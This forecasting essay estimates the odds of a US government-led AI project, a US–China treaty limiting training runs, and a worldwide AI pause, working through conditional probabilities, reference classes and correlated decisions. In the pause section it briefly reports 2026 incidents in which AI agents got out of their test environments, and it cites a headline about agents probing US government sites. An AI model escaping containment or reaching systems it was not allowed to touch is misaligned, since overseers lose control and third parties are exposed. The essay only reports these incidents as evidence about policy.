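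On the other side, four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role because it favors markets or lacks in-house expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could set up a project. Three said officials would more likely acquire a system after it existed and they understood its importance. One doubted that officials would notice a tenfold gain in research speed, and one doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with the leading companies.

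Several of these objections overlap, because a government that notices late also starts late and has to acquire what companies have already built. Multiplying the odds by a separate likelihood ratio for each of them would count that delay three times. The preference for a supporting role is a more independent objection, since it would apply even if officials saw AIR-10 coming years ahead.

The five policy experts averaged 40% and the six forecasters 28%. The experts had worked for bodies such as the Department of Defense, the CIA and a national laboratory, or in the public-sector divisions of AI companies. They may have known more about what agencies can do, or overestimated how readily agencies would do it. Superforecasters have beaten subject experts at forecasting about a year ahead, but there is little evidence of how accurate either group is over a decade. How the two groups are weighted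 hardly affects the result. Giving the forecasters two thirds of the weight yields 32%.

### Five routes that add up

The organizers divided a government-led project into five routes, defined so that no project could count under two of them.

| Route | Probability | Share of all government-led projects |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs in a consortium | 14% | 41% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% | 26% |
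| A government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% | 12% |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% | 12% |
| The government legally compels one company to build it | 3% | 9% |
| Total | 34% | 100% |

The probabilities can be added because the definitions assign each borderline case to only one route. Any project with two or more labs is a consortium, even if one lab is nationalized and another works under contract. If the government takes over a company before the final training effort begins, the project belongs to the government-lab route. Seven of the eleven participants gave five numbers that added up exactly to their overall forecast, and three were off by one point. The last participant was off by eight points, so at least one of that person's six numbers needed correcting.

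The consortium came first partly because its definition is broad, as two participants remarked. Four participants thought the government would not want to pick one of several strong companies. Government labs scored low because they are far behind the companies in computing power and talent. Takeovers and legal compulsion together received only 7% because participants saw little political support for either.

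Participants also estimated who would control a government-led project. They gave the military or an intelligence agency 46%, so the chance of a government-led project under such control is

0.34 × 0.46 = 16%

Multiplying two group averages can mislead if the people who gave high estimates on one question also gave high estimates on the other. The experts' estimates were higher on both, at 40% and 53% against the forecasters' 28% and 40%. Multiplying within each group and then averaging over the eleven participants still gives 16%, so the shortcut makes little difference here. Several participants at first overlooked that this question assumed a government-led project, which made their early answers invalid.

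A national security crisis would raise both the chance of a government-led project and the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project. Suppose a crisis has a 25% chance of happening. The chance of a government-led project is 60% with a crisis and about 25% without one. If there is a project, the chance of military or intelligence control is 60% with a crisis and about 35% without one. These invented numbers reproduce the group's overall estimates of 34% for a project and 46% for military or intelligence control of it. Once a crisis begins, the chance of a military or intelligence project is 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. A forecaster who raised only the chance of a government-led project would get 0.60 × 0.46 = 28%.

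All of these figures assume the workshop's condition that AIR-10 is first developed in the US by 2035. If a forecaster gives that condition, for illustration, an 80% chance, the probability that it happens through a government-led project is 0.80 × 0.34 = 27%, and the probability that it happens under military or intelligence control is 12.5%.

### Why discussion barely moved anyone

Participants' first forecasts strongly predicted their last ones, with an R² of 0.9. This means the first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the last ones, so people who started high mostly finished high. R² does not measure how far the group moved, since it would have been 1 if everyone had raised their forecast by ten points.

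Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall forecasts because of the historical data, and their comments mentioned megaprojects most often. The updates were small, and the discussion may have undone some of them, because participants' first forecasts predicted their final ones better than the forecasts they made just after seeing the data. The average interval stayed about 50 percentage points wide. The two participants with the lowest forecasts became less certain, and one widened a range of 2–16% to 0–35%.

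Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the uncertainty is hard to resolve, and note that an earlier tournament on existential risk also produced little convergence. Three hours may be too short for views to converge. People who work on AI policy also knew the arguments already and had probably taken them into account. The participants disagreed mainly about how soon AIR-10 would arrive and how a future president would react, and none of them had private information on either.

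One advantage of the lack of movement is that the final average still contains much of the information from eleven separate judgments, because people did not copy a confident speaker. But all eleven saw the same dataset, and any double counting in it could have pushed eight of them in the same direction.

### Metaculus's 13%

At the time of the workshop, Metaculus forecasters gave a 13% chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI. A 34% chance implies odds about 3.5 times higher. Transformative AI is generally a more demanding milestone than a tenfold gain in research speed, and several workshop participants expected the government to care more about later milestones. By that reasoning, the Metaculus forecast should have been the higher one.

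The phrase "government project" may explain more of the gap. A Metaculus forecaster could reasonably take it to mean a project inside the government. In the workshop's forecast, the routes ending in a government lab total 8%, or 22% with the consortium. The 13% lies between those figures, so the two groups may have disagreed mainly about the wording.

A looser definition can have the opposite effect. The play-money question *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* would resolve yes for any single government AI project worth at least $10 billion in either country. The project would not have to build an AIR-10, let alone the first one. In late 2025, the question's few traders gave such a project a 75% chance by 2030.

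### What 2026 implies for the estimate

The year's news mostly lowers the 34% estimate. Forecasters now expect automated AI research sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully capable automated programmer had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated programmer is a step towards AIR-10, though not AIR-10 itself, and participants thought an early arrival of AIR-10 would leave the government too little time.

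The administration has also intervened without taking over development. None of its 2026 measures, from the June directive to the September accord, meets both parts of the workshop's definition. The three bills before Congress would not meet it either, because a power to block dangerous models resembles the example of a White House that can stop a training run but never acquires the model.

Federal research programs follow the same pattern. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) invites university-led teams to propose fast research projects on AI problems in national security, which is the supporting role that four participants expected. Outside proposals also tend towards oversight. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to require transparency about automated AI research and to give the government's AI testing center at least $84 million a year. Some commentators want the government to do more. The Washington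 Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* cites the workshop and mentions the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but both are in the dataset, so a forecaster who has used it has already counted them.

The current administration's term ends in January 2029, so its preferences matter most if AIR-10 arrives before then. A forecaster can therefore split the estimate by date. The figures are illustrative, and those in the 2025 column were chosen to reproduce the workshop's 34%.

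| | 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AIR-10 arrives by the end of 2028, given the workshop's condition | 40% | 65% |
| Chance that it is government-led if it arrives by then | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that it is government-led if it arrives in 2029–2035 | 43% | 43% |
| Overall | 34% | 22% |

The earlier dates alone would lower the forecast to 28%, and the administration's choices alone to 30%. The last conditional probability stays the same because a new president could choose differently and companies' voluntary promises in 2026 are weak evidence about a crisis in 2032.

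A sharp rise in the estimate would be justified if a federal contract gave an agency both the power to stop a frontier training run and a copy of the resulting model, or if Congress received a large funding request for such a run. These signs could come late or stay secret. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that much of the best information about automated AI research remains inside companies. A company might therefore pass the AIR-10 threshold before officials, or the panel meant to resolve the question, knew about it.

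## A US–China agreement on training runs: two conditional steps and five classes of treaty

A limit on how developers train their models would need the agreement of at least two governments, whereas one government could decide on a government-led AI project alone. A country outside the limit could keep training and overtake those inside it. In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated a chance of about 40% that the United States and China would seriously negotiate such a limit, and expected a signed treaty to take about four years. Both estimates assume that alarm about AI has already spread through both countries.

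The agreement Guest had in mind would prohibit large training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, if they seemed likely to create a powerful system with aims its developers did not intend. Regulators would judge that risk from rough indicators such as how much computing power a run uses. AI chips would log their own activity and inspectors would visit data centers to catch cheating. Members would also stop selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

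### From alarm to serious talks

Guest's forecast starts from a "risk awareness moment", or Ram, after which an audience fears extreme risks from AI so much that drastic countermeasures become possible, though not certain. Guest preferred the term to "warning shot", which suggests a single sudden event, because concern can also build slowly. Different audiences can have their Rams at different times. An agreement on training runs would need a Ram among policy elites, and probably also among the general public, in at least one of the two countries. One country might be enough because a frightened government can offer the other an incentive to join. Guest nevertheless assumed Rams in both countries, since he expected them to come close together.

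The forecast also assumes that campaigners concerned about AI's long-term risks push hard for the agreement. Guest thought this would take 20 to 30 people, when only about 100 worked in that part of AI governance.

Given both conditions, Guest expected the US and its allies to agree informally on what they wanted before negotiating a treaty with China:

P(serious talks) = P(US and allies agree a position) × P(serious talks with China | agreed position) = 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%

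Guest rounds this to 40%. The 60% is above even odds because an audience that has had a Ram would see limits on training as a good way to reduce a danger it takes seriously. It is not higher because the allies might doubt that China would comply, dislike intrusive inspections, or want to keep their freedom to train large models. The second number is higher because it applies only where the US has already accepted the idea of a deal with China. The main remaining obstacle is that negotiations could fail, for example over inspections.

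Neither number comes from a reference class. Guest searched for data on how often proposed agreements between countries get made, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset. In the SB 1047 case, anyone can calculate a veto rate because California records every bill that reaches the governor, including the vetoed ones. Nobody keeps a similar record of treaties that governments suggested and then dropped, and a list compiled from memory would consist mostly of successes.

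Without a base rate, the result depends heavily on two judgments. The chance of serious talks is 25% if both are 15 points too high and 64% if both are 15 points too low.

### What the 40% leaves out

Serious talks are only one node on the way to a working agreement.

| Claim, given those above it | Guest's figure |
|---|---|
| Elites and the public in both countries have had Rams | none |
| Campaigners push hard for an agreement | none |
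| The US and its allies agree a position | 60% |
| Serious talks with China begin | 70% |
| The talks succeed if there is enough time | treated as certain |
| There is enough time | left open |
| Countries follow the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing | about 70% |

Guest acknowledged the missing estimates and did not present the 40% as the chance of a treaty. It is optimistic to assume that serious talks always succeed, given enough time, because a dispute over inspections can end talks three years after they start as well as prevent them from starting. If a quarter of serious talks failed for such reasons, the 42% would fall to 32%.

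The calculation also leaves out direct negotiations between Washington and Beijing, which would raise the total. Guest thought it about 50% likely that the two-step format was the easiest way to reach an agreement, and 30% likely that a direct deal was easier. The 60% and 70% apply only to the two-step format. If the two governments have a 10% chance of negotiating seriously without the allies in the 58% of cases where that format fails, the total rises by about 6 points, to 48%.

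### Five classes of treaty

Guest did find reference classes for how long negotiations take, and averaged five of them.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
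| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.5 |

Guest's table originally gave the longest time in each class instead of the mean. The corrected means reproduce the 4.5 years, so the mistake did not affect the estimate.

The safeguards class has a fifth of the weight but contributes 41% of the average. The other four classes average 2.66 / 0.80 = 3.3 years. Every ten points of weight moved from them to safeguards adds about 0.6 years to the overall average. Moving weight among the four changes it little, since their means all lie between 2.9 and 3.9 years.

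A good argument for keeping the safeguards class is that an agreement on AI training would also need outsiders to inspect a mostly civilian technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they were not building any. But the 9.4 years run from the date a country joined the treaty to the date its safeguards agreement took effect, so they include any delay before talks began and the time between signature and entry into force. The other classes are measured only up to signature. Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons may also have had little reason to hurry. The class is relevant to how long verification takes to set up, but it probably overstates how long the bargaining would take.

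The classes also overlap. Every agreement in the last class, security agreements proposed by great powers, is also in the fourth, all multilateral agreements. If the last class made up a quarter of the fourth, for example, its agreements would carry 35% of the total weight instead of the stated 30%. Some nuclear treaties also belong to two classes. SALT I, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, is in the first and is an obvious candidate for the second.

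This double counting barely changes the average, because the overlapping classes have similar means, but it has more effect on the uncertainty. Guest's combined distribution puts 90% of cases between 2.1 and 9.4 years, but the method treats the classes as independent. Guest noted that this makes the times look less varied than they are and tried to allow for it by judgment. Nuclear agreements also receive half the weight, and many of them share a common cause in the Cold War.

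All five classes contain only completed agreements. Failed negotiations have no signing date, so they are not included in the average. The 4.5 years is therefore the expected time to a treaty if talks succeed. To estimate the chance of a treaty by a given date, a forecaster also needs the chance that talks succeed.

Guest then adjusted the average to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because fear after a Ram would make leaders more motivated than those who negotiated most past treaties. Other considerations favored a longer estimate. Leaders might go slowly while they learned which measures worked, and Guest counts from the Ram, some months before formal talks.

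Guest described the distribution as roughly lognormal, which means that halving the time is about as likely as doubling it. With a median of four years, that gives:

| Time since the Rams | Chance that a successful negotiation has produced a signature |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% |
| 3 years | 25% |
| 4 years | 50% |
| 5 years | 70% |
| 8 years | 95% |

Dropping the safeguards class and making the same proportional adjustment would reduce the median to 2.9 years. The chance of a signature within three years would then double to about 52%. The choice of one reference class can therefore affect a near-term forecast more than the average suggests.

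### The Bristol attempt to complete the chain

A report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also written in 2023, addressed a question Guest had left open, which was whether an agreement would come in time to matter. It considered only policy elites, because the influence of public opinion was uncertain and there was little polling on AI risk in China.

The report estimated a 44% chance that US elites were already having a Ram. Members of Congress had begun to worry about systems such as GPT-4, but there was little political will for strict precautions. For China, the estimate was 57% in the main text and 54% in the summary. Chinese officials had called for human control of AI at the United Nations, and China already regulated algorithms but also wanted to catch up with the West. The report gave a 60% chance of a Ram by 2026 if none had happened yet.

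Guest was about 70% confident that if US elites had a Ram, Chinese elites would have one within a year, because both would see the same accidents and publications and would watch each other's reactions. This gives a 0.44 × 0.70 = 31% chance that both countries had reached a Ram. Multiplying 44% by 57% gives 25%, but that treats the two countries as independent.

| Countries with a Ram | Independent | Linked |
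|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 31% |
| Only one | 51% | 39% |
| Neither | 24% | 30% |

The link makes it more likely that both governments are frightened or that neither is, and less likely that only one is. If one frightened government is enough for a deal, the link lowers the chance of meeting that condition from 76% to 70%. If both must be frightened, the link raises the chance, as it would for a worldwide pause that needs many governments.

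The 31% combines two people's beliefs, so it should not count as either's forecast. Guest did not think either country's elites had had a Ram yet, and so would have rejected the 44%. The 70% also allows China an extra year, while the 57% is for 2023. Someone who accepted all three numbers would have to give China a 47% chance of having had a Ram if the US had not had one, which is plausible, but neither author said so.

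The Bristol report concluded that there was "at least a 40% chance" of enough time, but didn't show how it reached that number. It used Guest's four years for negotiation and added six to twelve months to get verification working. It said an agreement would probably lose its value about two years before transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth above 20% a year, because economies might by then depend too heavily on AI for governments to restrict it. For the arrival of such AI, the report cited a literature review that gave a 10% chance by 2025 and 50% by 2045. As a rough approximation, a straight line between those points gives 20% by 2030 and 26% by 2033.

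| | First Ram by 2023 | First Ram later, by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that at least one country has it | 70% | 18% |
| Agreement signed | 2027 | 2030 |
| Verification working | 2028 | 2031 |
| Transformative AI must come after | 2030 | 2033 |
| Chance that it does | 80% | 74% |
| Contribution | 56 points | 13 points |

The total is 69%, far above 40%. If the conclusion was also meant to include Guest's 42% chance of serious talks, the total is 29%, which is below 40%. "At least 40%" is consistent with 69%, but a forecaster who believed 69% would have little reason to put it that way. "At least 40%" also can't be given a Brier score, because it is a range rather than a single probability.

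The schedule is much tighter now. If both countries had a Ram in late 2026, the same steps would produce working verification in 2031 and would be in time only if transformative AI arrived after 2033. A forecaster who sees even odds of such AI arriving by then would give the agreement only a 50% chance of being in time.

### Metaculus on a treaty by 2030

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Its 2025 part resolved as no on 1 January 2025, so "by 2030" means before 2030 begins. A parallel question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks only whether both countries will have signed one. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* collects later forecasts on both questions.

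| Question | Date | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Party to a treaty | October 2025 | 16% | 25% |
| Treaty signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Treaty signed | October 2025 | 26% | 40% |

The passing of time explains nearly all of the fall from 20% to 16%, so the fall is little evidence of growing pessimism. If the chance of a treaty is the same each year, a 20% forecast made in October 2024 drops to about 16.5% a year later if no treaty has appeared.

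Wording makes a bigger difference. A country can sign a treaty and never ratify it, and US ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Since parties normally sign first, the October 2025 figures imply that if the two countries signed before 2030, there was a 62% chance (16/26) that they would also become parties before then. This ratio is rough because only 22 people had forecast on the first question and 26 on the second. Guest's agreement would count as signed but might never become a treaty, because Guest gave at least a 40% chance that it would begin as something less formal.

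By June 2026, 144 forecasters had answered a third question, which appears beside Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*. They gave a 9% chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Assuming a constant rate, that is equivalent to about 11% for the period from December 2026 to the start of 2030. Adjusting the treaty question's 16% for the 14 months from October 2025 to December 2026 reduces it to 12%. The treaty question excludes informal deals and the third question excludes treaties that only monitor AI, but the two estimates are about the same.

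By Guest's numbers, if both countries had their Rams today and campaigners were already pushing hard, the chance of a signature before 2030 would be 11%. That is the 42% chance of serious talks times a 26% chance of finishing within about three years. The Metaculus forecasters reach about the same figure without assuming any of those conditions. Either they expect weaker agreements to count or they think frightened governments could negotiate much faster than Guest estimated.

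Guest's numbers imply a 40% chance of a signature before 2035 on the same assumptions. The treaty question, adjusted for time, implies about 21%, so the two forecasts for 2030 agree partly by luck.

Two other forecasts deserve less weight. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave a 6% chance of a signed US–China agreement restricting frontier research before 2027. At that rate, the chance over the two and a half years of the Metaculus question would be about 18%, twice what its forecasters gave, but the Manifold market was thin. In Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, 11 forecasters gave an AI treaty a 1% chance if the US banned the Chinese-owned app or forced its sale, and 5% if it didn't. The condition was met, and no treaty followed. There are too few forecasts to learn much about treaties from them, but the forecasters treated the general state of US–China relations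 as affecting both the app's fate and the chance of a treaty.

Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, reports a panel's forecast from December 2026 of a 19% chance that deliberate restraint would delay, by at least a year, AI that outperforms top human experts. That figure covers US government orders and voluntary restraint by companies as well as any deal with China, so the chance that a deal alone causes such a delay should be lower.

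### Has a risk awareness moment happened?

In September 2026 the evidence for a Ram in the US was stronger than any available in 2023. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on slowing AI development, which the Atlantic Council assesses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports a bill that would permanently ban AI far beyond human ability and create a cabinet department to police the industry. On 23 September, 17 senators asked President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on developing and testing advanced models. They wanted technical means of verifying it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*) and asked him to consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators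 seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

But all 17 senators were Democrats, and the decision belonged to a Republican president. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Xi said AI must develop under human control. The bill, the letter and the companies' commitments also appeared within weeks of one another, just before a summit at which AI was high on the agenda, so a forecaster should treat them largely as signs of the same concern.

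The evidence on public opinion is also hard to interpret. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Many of them may have been thinking of jobs, electricity or inequality, but a Ram requires fear of extreme risks.

Chinese officials have become more worried about a different danger. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing fears American companies could build powerful hacking systems, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This fear gives Beijing a reason to support rules on misuse, but also a reason to build such systems itself. Beijing also sees AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead.

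No one can settle whether these events amount to a Ram, because "possible, though not inevitable" has no resolution criteria. A ban on superintelligence was possible in the sense that a senator proposed one. A stricter test would be whether either government had begun negotiating limits on training, or whether a chamber of Congress had passed them. Neither had happened by early December 2026, so there was no Ram by that test. The Bristol report's parts imply an 88% chance that at least one country would have had a Ram by 2026. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.77 under the stricter test and 0.01 under the loosest reading.

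### Talks without limits

The two governments had already agreed on some general principles. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together*. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this the first agreement of its kind. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

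The September summit in Washington went further. The two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments said the purpose of the dialogue was to "exchange views" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the working groups it created.

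Officials planned to share testing methods through the dialogue before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who also said that American companies needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the US had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work.

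None of these steps would count on Metaculus, since none is a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. They also don't match Guest's first node, because the US dealt with China directly instead of first agreeing a position with its allies. They do resemble a measure Guest considered in 2023, building trust through commitments on lower-stakes matters such as autonomous weapons. Guest expected some such commitments to do more good than harm, but had not worked out which to push for and was keener on ways to monitor computing power. The US–China steps are modest evidence for a later treaty, and they make the direct route that Guest's 40% omits look more important. The September and November agreements came from the same two leaders in one series of meetings, so the second adds little evidence beyond the first.

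### Drafts of an agreement

Written proposals have advanced further than the diplomacy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two sides distrust each other. A ready draft might save some negotiating time, but this one also requires limits on research, which Guest's version did not, and research is probably harder to inspect than a data center.

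*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* describes a lighter option, with restrictions that would apply only when models were close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge when that was. Governments might sign this more readily because it would restrict them little at first. The hard bargaining would come later, when someone had to declare a model too dangerous with a great deal of money and military advantage at stake.

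Some analysts think any agreement on limits is the wrong aim for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to a former official's call for an agreement that would constrain Chinese AI and, modestly, American AI, because this would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Successful cooperation could raise the chance of a larger treaty by building trust, or lower it by making one seem unnecessary.

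*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) poses a more direct challenge to Guest's 70%. It argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Guest expected a worried government to win over the other with incentives. If the US and its allies agree on a position that preserves the US lead, they would complete Guest's first step but make the second less likely. The 70% should therefore be lower for that kind of position and higher for one that lets China catch up, though the US and its allies are less likely to adopt the latter.

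Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they decide there to negotiate limits on training, or a way to verify them, that would justify raising the 11–12% probability of an agreement before 2030 by a large amount. Another promise to exchange views would not, because forecasters have known since September that the two governments are willing to talk.

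## A worldwide pause: how shared causes change the odds that many governments agree

A worldwide pause on advanced AI needs the agreement of every government that could build it, rather than just two as in a US–China agreement. With that many parties, the forecast depends mostly on how their decisions are linked.

An online debate in 2023 shows how much. An essay opposing a long pause gave a 10–50% chance that society would legally restrict advanced AI, with no fixed end date, and delay its spread by more than ten years. One commenter thought the chance of a worldwide pause was practically zero. The commenter listed ten parties that could compete even under sanctions: the US, China, the EU, the UK, Russia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. Giving each a 20% chance of pausing and multiplying yields

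0.2^10 = 0.0000001, or about 1 in 10 million

Another participant replied that the ten decisions are not independent. Governments would want a pause because of facts they can all see, such as AI being hard to control, and motives most of them share. The commenter agreed that the decisions were linked but still put the chance near zero.

### Ten parties with one shared reason

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger becomes plain to every government. If it does, each party joins the pause with probability 90%, and if it doesn't, with probability 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they keep each party's overall chance at the commenter's 20%:

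P(one named party joins) = 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 20%

P(all ten join) = 0.2 × 0.90^10 + 0.8 × 0.025^10 = 7%

P(at least one joins) = 1 − (0.2 × 0.10^10 + 0.8 × 0.975^10) = 38%

If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one party joins would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The shared cause makes a full pause about 700,000 times more likely, but makes it much less likely that at least one party pauses.

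| Parties that join | Independent decisions | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 62.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 77.2% | 17.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| 8 or 9 | 0.008% | 11.6% |
| All 10 | 0.00001% | 7.0% |

On average, two parties join in both columns. When the decisions are independent, at least one party usually joins, but all of them almost never do. With a shared cause, the joining is concentrated in the one future in five where the danger is plain. Most other futures then have no joiners, so "at least one" becomes less likely even as "all" becomes more likely.

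The chain rule gives the same answer. The first party has a 20% chance of joining. If it joins, the danger is probably clear, so the second has an 81% chance of joining. If both join, the third has a 90% chance. The commenter used 20% at all ten steps, although that figure is right only for the first.

However correlated the parties' decisions are, the chance that all ten join can't exceed the chance that the least willing one does. If each party has a 20% chance of joining, a pause that needs all ten has at most a 20% chance, which rules out most of the essay's 10–50% range. If the pause were a treaty signed before 2030, its probability would also be limited to roughly the 11–12% estimated for a US–China agreement by then.

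### Giving the cause its own node

To include a common cause in a tree, the forecaster puts it before the governments' decisions, gives it a probability, and estimates each decision separately in each branch. The forecaster then checks whether, within the branch where the danger is plain, news that Japan had joined would still change the estimate for Canada. If it would, the tree is missing another shared cause.

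Verification is a likely shared cause. Suppose that when the danger is plain, there is a 75% chance that governments can reliably check one another's compliance, and that each government joins with probability 98% if they can and 66% if they can't. Each government's average chance of joining is still 90%, but the overall chance that all ten join rises from 7% to 12%.

Alliances are another shared cause. One participant in the debate pointed out that the Western and Chinese alliance systems already cover most of the major powers. If seven of the ten parties followed Washington, only the decisions of the US, China and Russia would remain. Even if each of those three had an independent 20% chance of agreeing, the chance of a full pause would be 0.8%, almost 80,000 times the commenter's figure.

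A separate node also keeps a forecaster from counting the same evidence twice. In the original example, an announcement that one named party has joined raises the forecast for all ten from 7% to 35%. News that the danger has become plain also raises it to 35%. Each has a likelihood ratio of about 7, and applying that ratio twice would give 79%. The correct forecast after both is 39%, because the announcement was mainly evidence that the danger was plain, which the forecaster now knows.

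The hardest part is defining the node. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments, and none of the ten parties paused AI development. If those incidents had made the danger plain in the sense of the example, the chance that none of the parties would join a pause was 1 in 10 billion. Either the danger was not yet plain or the 90% is far too high. Defining "plain" as "plain enough to make governments stop" would justify the 90%, but only by almost assuming the outcome and moving all the real uncertainty into the 20%. It is better to name an observable event, such as an AI system causing deaths in several countries, and accept a conditional probability below 90%.

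That choice strongly affects the result because the conditional probability is raised to the tenth power. Lowering it from 90% to 80% cuts the chance of a full pause from 7% to 2%, and raising it to 95% increases the chance to 12%.

### When others' restraint makes defection pay

The commenter replied that the groups most likely to support a pause, such as workers who fear for their jobs, are larger in some countries than in others. In some countries the public also has no real vote, so the leaders would need reasons of their own. These are good objections to giving every party the same 90% chance of joining. If two of the ten had only a 40% chance of joining once the danger was plain, the chance of a full pause would fall from 7% to 1.4%, which is still more than 100,000 times the product of ten independent chances.

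The commenter also argued that the reward for defecting grows as more parties pause. A government that continues alone could gain an overwhelming military and economic lead, so each government that joins the pause gives the rest a stronger reason to stay out. This would make their decisions negatively correlated.

Suppose two parties each have a 50% chance of pausing. If they decide independently, there is a 25% chance that both pause and a 75% chance that at least one does. Now suppose the second party has a 30% chance of pausing if the first does and a 70% chance if it doesn't. The second party's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance that both pause falls to 15% and the chance that at least one does rises to 85%. A shared cause has the opposite effect, making it more likely that both pause and less likely that at least one does.

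Both kinds of link can operate together. Suppose that once the danger is plain, the first party joins with probability 90%, and each party that joins lowers the next one's probability by five percentage points, so the tenth joins with probability 45% if the first nine have. The overall chance of a full pause is then 0.3%. The negative link accounts for only part of the drop from 7%, because the later parties are also less likely to join overall than in the original example.

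Current policy shows this kind of rivalry. President Trump said in September that the US was far ahead of China and meant to stay there, so it would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A leader who reasons this way would see a Chinese pause as a chance to extend the lead.

The strength of the negative link depends on what governments fear. If they mainly fear that a rival will use AI against them, the last one still building has the most to gain. If they fear that nobody can control the system, defecting gains a government nothing, because it would lose control too. Another participant in the debate observed that dictators work hard to stay in power and wouldn't want to lose it to a superintelligence. The commenter conceded part of this, writing that a technology that always blew up on its makers would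 be different. The tree should therefore have separate branches for fear of rivals and fear of losing control, because the same degree of alarm could lead to a race in one and a pause in the other.

The commenter also said that a country far behind has little reason to race and should license the technology instead. That weakens the case for counting ten parties, since countries that were never going to build advanced AI don't need to be persuaded to stop. If only the US and China mattered, the shared-cause example would give a 16% chance that both pause.

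The number of parties that must join could also grow. The essay estimated that training a human-level system might eventually cost only about $1 million, and that the price of computing power has halved every two to three years. If a global ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about three and a half halvings would cancel the increase within seven to ten years, and better algorithms would cancel it sooner. More governments, and eventually private groups, could then break the pause. With 20 parties instead of ten, the chance that all join falls from 7% to 2.4%.

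### Moratoriums as a reference class

The essay drew its analogues from past moratoriums. Some were soon lifted, while others turned into lasting restrictions.

| Moratorium | What followed | Shared with an AI pause | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms), 1974 | Scientists resumed under safety rules | Researchers feared their own work | Few laboratories and little money at stake |
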